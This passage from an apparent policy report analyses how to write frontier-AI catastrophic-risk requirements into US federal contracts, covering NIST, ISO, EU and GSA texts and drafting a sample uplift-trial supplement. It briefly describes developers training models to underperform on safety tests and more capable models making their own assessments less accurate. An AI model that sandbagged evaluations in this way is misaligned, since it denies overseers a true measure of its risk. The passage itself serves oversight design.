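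CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the AI Act. Providers have some time to adopt it because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

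### How far this carries over to catastrophic risk

The Commission's decision shows only that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit a particular law, not that the standard is bad at what it was written for, and US agencies have no duty to follow the AI Act. But the reasoning applies more strongly to catastrophic risk than to the risks of most systems the Europeans had in mind. A developer's losses from contributing to a mass-casualty attack are limited to what it owns, while the harm to other people has no such limit. Risk criteria based on the company's objectives will tend to leave out any harm beyond what the company itself can lose.

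EN 18286 would be a poor replacement in a contract with a frontier developer. It supports duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Act mostly identifies by their intended purpose, and no general model is intended to help someone make a weapon. The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems, but it contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no rules on protecting model weights.

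The Commission also left the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models out of its request to the standards bodies. It has endorsed a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for those models, but the code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. So although Europe has replaced ISO/IEC 42001 for systems such as hiring software, it still has no listed standard that an authority could use to judge B's limit of 3.

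## Writing a standard into a federal contract

If a US agency cites one of these documents despite its gaps, the contract needs more precise wording than "The contractor shall follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". That sentence names no edition, relies on the vague verb "follow" and leaves all of NIST's advice optional. Careful wording can fix those problems. It can also settle who chooses Contractor B's limit and whether B can change it later, but it can't show whether a limit of 3 is safe.

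### Which edition, and whether revisions bind

An undated reference is likely to cause a dispute once the document changes, and NIST is already revising the AI RMF. Suppose B signs a contract this month that requires "the NIST AI RMF", and next summer NIST publishes a second version with a firmer passage on stopping development. The agency will say that B must follow the current text, and B will say that it priced its bid on version 1.0, the only version available at the time.

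The drafter can prevent this by naming one edition, such as "NIST AI 100-1, January 2023". Alternatively, the drafter can add "or any successor document", so that each revision binds B automatically. That keeps the clause up to date, but it also lets NIST change the contract's terms, including by weakening them. If NIST removed the sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present, the agency would lose it halfway through the contract. B could also ask for more money whenever a revision added work.

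Federal practice leans towards fixed editions. When an agency incorporates a publication into a regulation, the Office of the Federal Register approves one edition, and the approval doesn't cover later amendments. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long directed contracting officers to give the dates of the government specifications they cite. A reasonable compromise is to fix the edition but let the contracting officer substitute a newer one by written modification, with time for the contractor to adapt.

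The same choice matters more for B's own safety framework, because B writes the revisions. If the contract only requires B to comply with "its safety framework", B can raise its limit to 4 the week before a release and still comply. The contract should therefore attach a dated copy of the framework and require the agency's written approval for any change that raises a threshold or drops a safeguard. B could still tighten its limits without approval.

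### "Implement", "be consistent with" or "describe"

Suppose the contract cites the draft AI 800-1, and B releases its model without any red-teaming. If B had to "implement" Practice 4.2, which covers red-teaming, it is in breach unless it can show that it did something else equally good. If B's work only had to be "consistent with" the draft, B can argue that NIST lets developers use their own methods and that B's in-house tests were close enough. If B only had to "describe" how it uses the draft, it can write "We did not conduct red-teaming for this release" and meet its obligation.

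"Implement" is the strongest of these verbs, but how much it requires depends on the document it refers to. If a clause requires a contractor to implement the AI RMF, the drafter still has to specify which subcategories are required.

"Consistent with" works when the cited document contains prohibitions or fixed values that a contractor could contradict. The AI RMF has very few, so A's limit of 1.5, B's limit of 3 and a limit of 10 would all be consistent with it.

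A clause that only requires the contractor to describe its practices is weak, but it takes bidders little effort to meet and gives the agency something to compare. Requiring the contractor to follow its description makes the clause much stronger: "The contractor shall describe how it applies Practices 4.1 and 4.2, and shall do what it describes." This wording gives bidders a reason to describe as little as possible, so the agency should judge the descriptions before it awards the contract, while it can still turn a bidder down.

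### From "should" to "shall"

ISO/IEC 42001 already contains "shall" sentences. The NIST documents mostly contain outcomes and advice. A drafter might try to turn these into duties with one line: "In this contract, 'should' means 'shall'." This works for some of AI 800-1, but a duty to "consider" a margin of safety would bind B little more than the advice does, and the line wouldn't affect the many sentences in the appendices that use "can" or "may". It would also turn the AI 800-1 draft's two different pieces of advice on protecting model weights into two different duties.

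Rewriting a few chosen passages takes longer and works better. A drafter could, for example, turn NIST's advice on sample sizes for uplift studies into a duty:

"The contractor shall apply the safeguards in Annex 1 before release unless an uplift trial yields a ratio whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the limit the agency has approved."

With 50 people in each group, the upper end of B's interval is 3.5, so B would have to apply the extra safeguards even if the agency had approved B's own limit of 3. With 500 people in each group, the upper end is about 2.22, so B could release without the extra safeguards under a limit of 3, but not under a limit of 1.5. Once the contract also specifies the comparison group, two assessors with the same data should reach the same verdict.

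This wording also accounts for NIST's concession that developers may be unable to meet some objectives with current science. If B can't run a large enough trial, it applies the safeguards, so the contract doesn't require a trial that B can't run. However, the limit and the contents of Annex 1 come from the agency, not NIST.

### Letting the public read an ISO standard

An agency can copy NIST's text into a contract, because US copyright law does not protect works that federal employees write as part of their jobs. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in ISO/IEC 42001, so if a contract cites that standard, journalists and congressional aides have to buy a copy to see what the contractor has promised.

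Federal law requires that a document incorporated into a regulation be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The American National Standards Institute runs a website where anyone can read many such standards for free, though not download them. The requirement doesn't cover a clause in a single contract, but it would apply if an agency wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into its acquisition regulations. For individual purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long had a standard provision for telling bidders where they can examine a specification that the agency can't hand out.

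In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts standards online, against three standards organisations. The court held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law is generally fair use. It is doubtful whether the ruling covers a standard that appears only in a contract, because the court relied on the public's interest in reading the law.

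The agency could negotiate read-only access with the publisher. It could also write the duties it cares about in its own words, since copyright protects ISO's wording but not the idea of assessing foreseeable misuse. Rewriting them is probably the better choice for a drafter who needs only five or six duties from the standard, because it makes the contract readable and lets the drafter correct weak points in the original.

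### How far the preference for consensus standards goes

A contractor may object that the agency should have cited ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing its own terms. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act does favor standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in 2016, explains how agencies should apply the Act. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek general agreement.

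An agency may depart from this preference and use a government-unique standard if the consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must report its reasons. Under the circular, a standard is impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs. An agency would struggle to justify writing its own management system standard when ISO/IEC 42001 exists. But ISO sets no limit on how much a model may help a novice make a weapon, so an agency that sets one would not be replacing a consensus standard.

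The circular also lets agencies decide how much risk is acceptable when they regulate, but encourages them to use consensus standards for test methods, so that everyone checks the limit in the same way. A contract could divide B's case similarly, with the agency approving the limit of 1.5 and a consensus standard specifying how to run the trial. No consensus standard for uplift trials seems to exist yet. The nearest text is NIST's draft from November 2026.

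### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a contractor to supply, on request, "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", but did not specify an edition of the framework. The requirement covered the contractor's documents, not its conduct, and was limited to documentation that already existed commercially. B could have sent its system card, the summary of tests and limitations that developers publish with a model.

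GSA published a second draft in June that covered only large language models that process government data, whereas the first had covered all AI capabilities. The second draft defined four supply-chain roles by reference to Appendix A of AI RMF 1.0, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A developer trains the model, a system operator hosts it, a system integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Each role had its own duties, which the prime contractor had to pass on.

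GSA now specified an edition of the AI RMF, but used it only for definitions. That is a sensible use of voluntary guidance, since definitions don't need criteria for compliance, but it doesn't require anyone to manage risk.

GSA removed the four definitions from the final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clearest remaining trace of the AI RMF is in the rule on subcontractors. If a model processes government data, the prime contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor that designs, develops or deploys it, or that operates and monitors it. The clause's names for these four kinds of work match the first four categories of task in Appendix A of the AI RMF. None of the three versions seems to require contractors to implement the framework itself. The final clause does cite another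 NIST document, SP 800-53, by revision number, but only to help define open-source components.

#### Data and accuracy, not catastrophe

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of the June draft, describes the subject as basic safeguarding of data. Most of the duties concern who owns the government's data, who may see it and what the contractor may do with it. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final version also requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

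A few provisions relate more closely to catastrophic risk. The government may test the model for safety and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails. If B removed a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, it would have to tell the agency. But the clause sets no minimum for guardrails, so B would have nothing to report if its model never had the filter.

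The wording on truthfulness changed with each version. In March contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed principles including truthfulness and neutrality. In June GSA dropped that qualifier, so contractors had to "ensure" that their systems followed the principles (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that no current model can guarantee truthful answers. The coalition also argued that terms such as "neutral, nonpartisan" lack "objective, testable criteria", so contracting officers would enforce them inconsistently. It suggested citing an established evaluation framework. GSA instead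 removed most of the language on neutrality and required contractors to make reasonable efforts.

A clause requiring "adequate safeguards against catastrophic misuse" would draw the same complaint, and the complaint would be partly justified. A drafter who wants to keep a firm verb needs to have the criteria ready before industry comments arrive.

#### Who the clause binds, and what it overrides

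Suppose an agency buys access to B's model from a reseller that hosts the model on its own servers. B trained the model but never handles the agency's data. As Will reported, GSA now applies the subcontractor duties only to companies that do. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for a clause about data, but obligations about catastrophic risk should follow the model's authorship, because B chose the limit of 3, ran the trial and holds the weights.

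The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also noted that resellers and integrators often can't see a model's training data or internal workings and can't make the developer disclose them. A safety framework condition therefore has to cover the developer, either through a direct agreement or a signed statement that the reseller must obtain from the developer before selling the model. The drafter should also specify which records the developer has to hand over. GSA's June draft said that contractors need not disclose trade secrets, and B might well claim that its trial data is a trade secret.

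Another problem is that the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A safety framework is a contractor policy, and GSA's March draft shows how the two could conflict. It said that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the contractor's discretionary policies. A model that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen arguably violates that requirement.

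Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft kept this provision. Pullin and colleagues reported that GSA had dropped it, as did Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), while Letson and colleagues listed it among the provisions that had stayed largely the same. A drafter can avoid the question with one sentence stating that safeguards under the approved safety framework prevail over the contract's other terms.

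### A bill that would have NIST write minimum requirements

Congress has considered a more direct route. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2023 that would have required federal agencies to use the AI RMF, and Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced a House version in January 2024. Both bills would also have led to contract clauses on AI suppliers' compliance with the framework, but neither became law. The framework would have been just as flexible under these bills, so B could have complied without changing its limit of 3.

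Lieu's new bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (H.R. 8819, May 2026), still has the stated purpose of requiring agencies to use the AI RMF, but its main provisions direct NIST to write new standards and guidelines, "including minimum requirements". As far as practicable, these would have to be consistent with the AI RMF and Circular A-119 and "enable conformity assessment". NIST would send standards it judged ready for widespread use to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make them binding on agencies. NIST would also look for gaps in the existing standards for testing AI that agencies buy.

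The change from "use the framework" to "write something an assessor can check" is an improvement, but the bill doesn't settle how strict the minimum should be. The bill would let NIST require only that a developer have a documented risk tolerance. That would be a minimum requirement consistent with the AI RMF, and an assessor could check it in five minutes. B would pass. The bill would also let NIST require a tolerance that the purchasing agency has approved, which would be far more useful here.

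The bill's scope is also narrow for this purpose. The standards would cover AI systems that agencies use or operate, or that contractors operate for them, so they would probably not cover a model still in training at B's laboratory. The bill excludes national security systems, although it would have NIST study how agencies manage AI risk in them. It also defines the framework as NIST AI 100-1 "or any successor document", so a NIST revision would change what the new standards must be consistent with. Congress does not seem to have acted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

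### California's duty to describe

California chose the weakest of the three verbs and then strengthened it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not name the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, let alone an edition.

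B could probably meet this part of the law with one sentence: "We have reviewed the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted the elements that suit our models." It would be a poor description, but California's law doesn't specify how much of any standard a developer must adopt.

However, SB 53 requires developers to implement and comply with the frameworks they publish, and it prohibits materially false statements about whether they do. If B writes that it follows Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1 and then skips the red-teaming, it has broken the law and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. B must also describe how it sets its thresholds and then apply them, but the law does not require B's limit to be below 3.

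SB 53 is mainly useful to a federal drafter as a source of documents. A large developer already has a published framework that it must follow, so the agency can attach a dated copy to the contract without asking for a new one. The agency still has to decide whether that framework is good enough.

### How SP 800-171 became enforceable

Cybersecurity is the best example of voluntary NIST guidance becoming a contract requirement that a company could fail to meet. NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015 to protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that is not classified, such as technical drawings of aircraft parts. Defence contractors keep a lot of it on their own computers. NIST derived the requirements from controls that federal agencies already used for their systems.

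The Department of Defense then added a clause to its contracts requiring contractors to implement the document by the end of 2017. To show implementation, the department accepted a written security plan together with plans for fixing whatever was missing, so a contractor could meet the deadline with many of the requirements still unmet.

Over the next few years NIST and the department made it harder to claim compliance without achieving it. In 2018 NIST published a companion guide, SP 800-171A, which breaks the 110 requirements into 320 statements that an assessor can find true or false. For example, one requirement calls for multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. The assessor checks separately whether the contractor has identified its privileged accounts and whether it uses multifactor authentication for local access to those accounts, for network access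 to them, and for network access to ordinary accounts. The assessor can examine records, interview staff and test the system.

The department then added a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, and the lowest possible score is −203. It loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication, and three if it has it only for remote and privileged users. From late 2020, contractors subject to SP 800-171 needed a recent score in a government database to win new contracts, and most scored themselves.

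The original clause required the version in effect when the department invited bids, so a new revision would have applied automatically to every new contract. In May 2024, days before NIST published Revision 3, the department fixed the requirement at Revision 2. Revision 3 reorganised the document into 97 requirements, but the scoring method and assessor training still followed the old list. Contractors therefore kept working to the 2020 text, which was older but gave everyone a stable target.

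The last step was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, under which an independent assessor has to certify many of the contractors that hold this kind of information. A contractor needs at least 88 of the 110 points for a conditional pass and then has 180 days to fix what remains, though it can't postpone some of the most important requirements. The programme entered contracts in November 2025, mostly requiring self-assessment, and its timetable brought in outside certification more widely from 10 November 2026. It is too early to know how much difference outside certification will make.

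### What happened when contractors checked themselves

The department added these checks because contractors weren't doing what they had agreed to do. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently put required security controls in place, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

Scoring did not fix this. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors conducted for CyberSheath, 87% had a score below 70. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it had a reason to publicise bad results, but the contractors who reported the scores had little reason to understate them.

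High scores were a bigger worry. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the government's database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment.

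We can't tell from these cases how common false scores are, since prosecutors only bring the cases they find. A 246-point gap is hard to explain as a difference of opinion, which made the case against MORSECORP much easier to bring. If B declared that it followed the AI RMF with a limit of 3, an outside consultant could call the limit reckless, but prosecutors would find it very hard to show that the declaration was false.

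### Why assessors can work with it

The MORSECORP consultant could contradict the company's score because most of the requirements in SP 800-171 describe a condition that either exists or doesn't. For example, an assessor can test multifactor authentication by trying to log in without the second factor. For MAP 1.5 of the AI RMF, the equivalent check is whether the contractor has written down a risk tolerance, which B has done.

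The contractor must also meet all 110 requirements unless the department agrees in writing that one is irrelevant or that an alternative protects the information equally well. ISO/IEC 42001 and AI 800-1 give B much more choice over which measures to adopt.

More importantly, the government decided how much protection the information needed before any contractor saw the document. NIST assumed a leak would cause a moderate level of harm and chose requirements to match. A contractor that considered its drawings unimportant could not pick a lower level. Nobody in government has decided how much protection is needed against catastrophic risk from AI, so each developer decides for itself.

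SP 800-171 shares B's problem to some extent, though. Revision 2 requires contractors to limit failed login attempts but doesn't set a number. Under the companion guide, the assessor checks that the contractor has defined a limit and applies it, so a contractor that allowed 500 guesses could argue that it complied. NIST addressed this in Revision 3 by leaving marked blanks for such values, which a federal agency can fill in. The department published its own values in April 2025.

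Someone drafting an AI contract could copy that method by writing a requirement with a blank for the agency to fill in, such as "The contractor shall not release a model whose uplift ratio exceeds [value set by the agency] without the safeguards in Annex 1." The department could draw on decades of experience with passwords when it filled in its blanks, but very little evidence links an uplift ratio to the chance of an attack. The agency would therefore have to use its judgement to set the value, but the decision would no longer be left to the contractor.

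### Whether section 1513 extends the model to AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, applies the SP 800-171 approach to AI, but only for security. It directs the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires, including the model weights. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, supply chains and theft. Congress told the department to draw on existing NIST publications, build on programmes such as CMMC, and set stricter protection for the most capable systems.

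This would fill a gap in CMMC. CMMC covers the systems that hold or help protect the government's controlled information, and B's weights are usually B's own property. B could therefore score a perfect 110 on the network where it keeps defence documents while storing its weights on a poorly protected server elsewhere. Under section 1513, the department could set requirements for that server too.

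Weight security is also the part of a safety framework best suited to this kind of checking. An assessor can find out how many employees can copy the weights, whether a second person must approve a transfer, and whether an alarm goes off when a large file leaves the network. Section 1513 doesn't cover uplift trials, thresholds for dangerous capabilities or decisions to release a model.

Section 1513 does not bind contractors by itself, so B's duties under it begin only when the department puts them in a contract. The law permits the department to amend its contract rules to require the new practices, but does not oblige it to do so. The law also set a deadline of June 2026 for a progress report to Congress.

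## Adding the catastrophic-risk requirements the standards lack

Section 1513 may give defence contracts firm rules on protecting model weights, but drafters who also want rules on uplift trials, thresholds and release decisions have to write their own. The contract can use a published standard for the topics that standard covers well and add a supplement for the rest. How much the supplement has to cover depends on which standard the contract uses.

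### An AI RMF profile from Berkeley

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, adapts the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. Version 1.1 seems to be the latest. The profile follows the AI RMF's subcategories, so a contract that requires MAP 1.5 can also cite the matching Berkeley guidance. It also marks some steps as high priority, which partly supplies the agreed priorities that Ee and colleagues wanted in 2023.

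The Berkeley researchers' version differs most clearly from NIST's Generative AI Profile at MAP 1.5, where NIST offered no actions. The researchers tell developers to set tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and they repeat NIST's sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present. A contractor working through their version would therefore find the instruction to stop, which NIST's Core omits.

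But the developer still sets the threshold, and Contractor B would say that its limit of 3 prevents unacceptable risk. The Berkeley team acknowledged this gap in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press article that asked policymakers to establish "unacceptable-risk criteria", make the standards mandatory and give regulators the means to enforce them. A contract that cites the profile would have to include its own criteria, mandate and means of enforcement.

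### AI 800-1 with compulsory documentation

A drafter could make the 36 items of documentation in AI 800-1 mandatory with one sentence. For a shorter list, the drafter could follow NIST's advice to third-party evaluators and concentrate on the documentation for Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6 (identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring misuse).

An assessor using the full list would still have no grounds for rejecting B's reasons for its limit of 3. NIST also warns that developers may lack the expertise to assess some misuse risks, because information about chemical and biological weapons can be closely guarded. The government has access to classified work on those risks that B may not have, which is a good argument for having the agency set the limit.

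### ISO/IEC 42001 with the blanks filled in

Most of the weaknesses of ISO/IEC 42001 come from choices that the standard leaves to the organisation. A contract can make those choices instead:

"The scope under Clause 4.3 shall include every team that trains, tests or runs the model. The impact assessment under Clause 6.1.4 shall cover biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and loss of control. The risk criteria under Clause 6.1.1 shall include the limits in the agency's annex."

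A release that broke the agency's limit would then be a nonconformity, so this is the best available way to make sure a contractor keeps to a limit after signing. It gives almost no guidance on how to run the trial, so the annex would also need to cover that.

### Frontier standards in preparation

A drafter could also wait for a standard written for frontier models. The most relevant US project is INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits INCITS, the committee developing the framework, so it should count as a consensus standard that federal agencies have a reason to prefer. In June 2026, INCITS was still inviting people to take part.

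The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, backs the project and has already published on some of the same topics. Its *Publications* page lists a 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, reports from the same year on risk thresholds and third-party assessments, and a February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks. This work could speed up the standard. It has also given the companies the standard would bind a head start in drafting it, though a consensus body is supposed to balance their interests against those of others.

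ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover benchmarking and red-teaming of large language models. Its editor, James Gealy, co-authored the Oxford memo. He also leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. Preliminary items come before formal projects, which commonly take about three years to produce an ISO standard.

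NIST's own relevant efforts are the November draft on measuring uplift and the Zero Draft project, in which NIST writes an early text for a standards body to take over. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responded to a Zero Draft outline on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Progress may be slow. ABC News reported that the NIST centre responsible for this area hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. None of these projects has announced a numerical limit on uplift, so an agency that waits could still end up with a standard that lets B choose 3. It makes more sense to write the supplement now and let the contracting officer substitute a frontier standard later, as long as doing so doesn't loosen any limit.

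### How specific the European code is

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is written for frontier models, goes much further than the standards. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get round. The code also requires a report giving the company's reasons for going ahead and, under specified conditions, outside assessors. B would have to leave a margin below its limit of 3, which might lower the limit to 2.5 or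 2. But the code sets no maximum for the limit itself, and B could report its risk as a word such as "moderate".

### A supplement on biological misuse

The supplement below builds on AI 800-1, which has the most detail on running a trial. All the figures are invented, because no government or standards body seems to have published a numerical limit on uplift.

1. "AI 800-1" means NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025. The contractor shall carry out Practices 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1 for the threat of a lone novice who wants to release a known pathogen, and shall keep all the documentation listed under them.
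2. Before release, the contractor shall run an uplift trial with a harmless laboratory task. It shall assign novices at random to one of two groups. One group shall use the model with its refusals and filters switched off. The other shall use the internet, but no AI model released after 2023.
3. The limit is a success ratio of 1.5.
4. The contractor shall not release the model without the safeguards in Annex 1 unless the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies below the limit.
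5. The safeguards count only if a red team that the agency has approved spends 200 hours trying to get past them and obtains answers to no more than 2 of the 20 questions in Annex 2.

Annex 1 might require identity checks for anyone who wants laboratory help and a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. The agency holds the questions in Annex 2 and shows them only to the red team.

#### Contractors A and B under the supplement

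Suppose both contractors ran their trials on these terms, with 500 people in each group, and both again got a ratio of 1.8, with an interval from 1.46 to 2.22. Neither could then release its model without the Annex 1 safeguards.

A already has the required safeguards, because its own framework called for strong ones above 1.5. The red team gets an answer to one question out of 20, and A releases its model. B has only its ordinary safeguards, and the red team gets 14 answers. B can't release its model until it has added the missing safeguards and the red team has tried again.

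The two models are equally capable of helping a poisoner, but the contractors now get different verdicts because only A has put safeguards in place against that use. A would also have failed if its only safeguard had been a filter for the word "anthrax". B may keep the limit of 3 in its own framework, but the limit no longer helps it pass. An assessor needs the interval, the list of safeguards and the red team's score, and a second assessor with the same records should reach the same verdict.

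#### When the interval spans the limit

Clause 4 requires the contractor to show that the ratio is below the limit, and to apply the safeguards if the data can't settle the matter. It doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous. B therefore has to apply the safeguards even though the interval starts at 1.46, which means the trial hasn't proved that the true ratio is above 1.5.

Even a harmless model would need a large trial to pass this test. Suppose a model gives novices no help, so 20% succeed in both groups. The developer would need about 380 people in each group for an 80% chance of getting the whole interval below 1.5. If the model multiplied the success rate by 1.2, which is still under the limit, the developer would need about 1,100 in each group. Many developers would skip the trial and install the safeguards, and the supplement should explicitly allow this. Honest biologists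 would then have to prove their identity to use a model that may not need the precaution. An agency that thought this too strict could accept a 90% interval, which would reduce the 380 people per group to about 300.

Luck can also work in B's favour. A model whose true ratio was exactly 1.5 would pass about one time in 40. If B quietly ran ten trials and submitted the best, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 22%. So the supplement needs another clause:

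6. The contractor shall register each trial with the agency before it starts, and shall calculate the interval from all registered trials together.

#### When the contractor picks an easier task

Clause 2 lets the contractor choose the laboratory task, and B could exploit that without faking anything. Suppose B picks a task that 70% of novices can do without the model and 90% can do with it. The model has helped a lot of people, but the ratio is only 1.29. With 500 people in each group, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.37, so B releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

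No model could exceed the limit on that task, because even if every novice succeeded with the model, the ratio would be only 100/70, or 1.43. B could also quote AI 800-1's advice that a stand-in task should be at least as easy as the real one. But when the result is a ratio, following that advice makes the limit harder to exceed, because more novices succeed at an easy task without the model.

One more clause closes the gap:

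7. The agency shall choose the task. A trial counts only if no more than 30% of the comparison group succeed.

At 30%, the ratio can be as high as 3.3. A contractor that recruits biology graduates and calls them novices would also fail the clause, since too many of them would succeed unaided. The clause doesn't need a minimum success rate, because B wouldn't benefit from a very hard task. If only five of the 500 people in each group succeeded, the ratio would be 1, but the upper end of the interval would be about 3.4 and B would have to install the safeguards.

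### The case against being this specific

Many people who work on AI risk would object to clause 3. Their best support is *Open Problems*, in which Ziosi and colleagues list the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions, so supporters of the clause can cite it too.

#### Immature measurement

The paper describes a serious shortage of good, widely used evaluations. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and testers may not draw out everything a model can do. Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do, whereas risk also depends on who wants to do harm and what stands in their way. Ziosi and colleagues add that a number can create a false sense of precision. Researchers are still working on the technical foundations of AI risk modeling, the subject of a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*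 (Jackson, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

These points count against treating 1.5 as a scientific finding, but the contract should still include a number, because without clause 3 B would pick one itself, and B wants to sell its model. If the US government instead acts without published criteria, developers have to guess the limit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria", and wants federal minimum standards for developers' frameworks. A developer might well prefer a published limit, even a debatable one.

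Ziosi and colleagues also sort their problems by type, which helps to show what a contract can fix. They put designing valid, reproducible capability tests under a lack of scientific consensus, which a contract clause cannot supply. But they class the inconsistent use of risk criteria as a failure of implementation. Some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, others as a point at which to add safeguards, and many leave out a safety margin. The paper puts the choice of comparison group in the same class, since developers variously compare a new model with human performance, their own last model or a competitor's. A buyer can already settle both implementation problems in its own contracts.

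A limit can also have more than one threshold. The paper cites the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the general principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. An agency unsure about 1.5 could similarly require ordinary safeguards below 1.5, the Annex 1 safeguards from 1.5 to 3, and its written consent for any release above 3. That would also make use of B's number, though as a ceiling.

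#### Rules that age

A clause written in December 2026 may be outdated a year later. This is especially likely for Clause 2, because it compares every model with the AI of 2023. As models improve, they will probably all exceed 1.5, and the trial will no longer distinguish between them. If criminals can by then download an equally capable model for free, B will question whether its safeguards still protect anyone.

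Moving the baseline forward each year would be worse, because small increases would add up unnoticed, as they could under AI 800-1. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. On balance, the safer default is a fixed baseline that the agency must review by a set date. The agency can keep the limit, the task and the safeguards in annexes and update them by written modification, as it would update the edition of a standard. A contract is also a better place than a statute for a rule that might be wrong, because a contract binds one supplier for a few years.

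#### Tests that contractors game

Once B's ability to sell its model depends on the 1.5 threshold, B has a reason to train the model to do badly on the test, and a more specific target than a vague requirement would give it. The paper reports that companies may game thresholds and definitions, and that more capable models can themselves make an assessment less accurate.

But a vague requirement is even easier to satisfy, since B can meet it with a well-written paragraph. The better defence is to keep the contractor away from the test. NIST has started to build the tools for this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models on exclusive data. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with NIST's centre.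 An agency could use a test like DualChem to decide which models need a full uplift trial. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so the agency should ask who else has seen the questions.

The choice of tester matters as much as the contents of the test. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Under clause 5, B could still hire a friendly red team and submit it for approval. It would be better for the agency to assign a team from a list, rotate the teams, and have B pay into a common fund.

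### Why loss of control needs different terms

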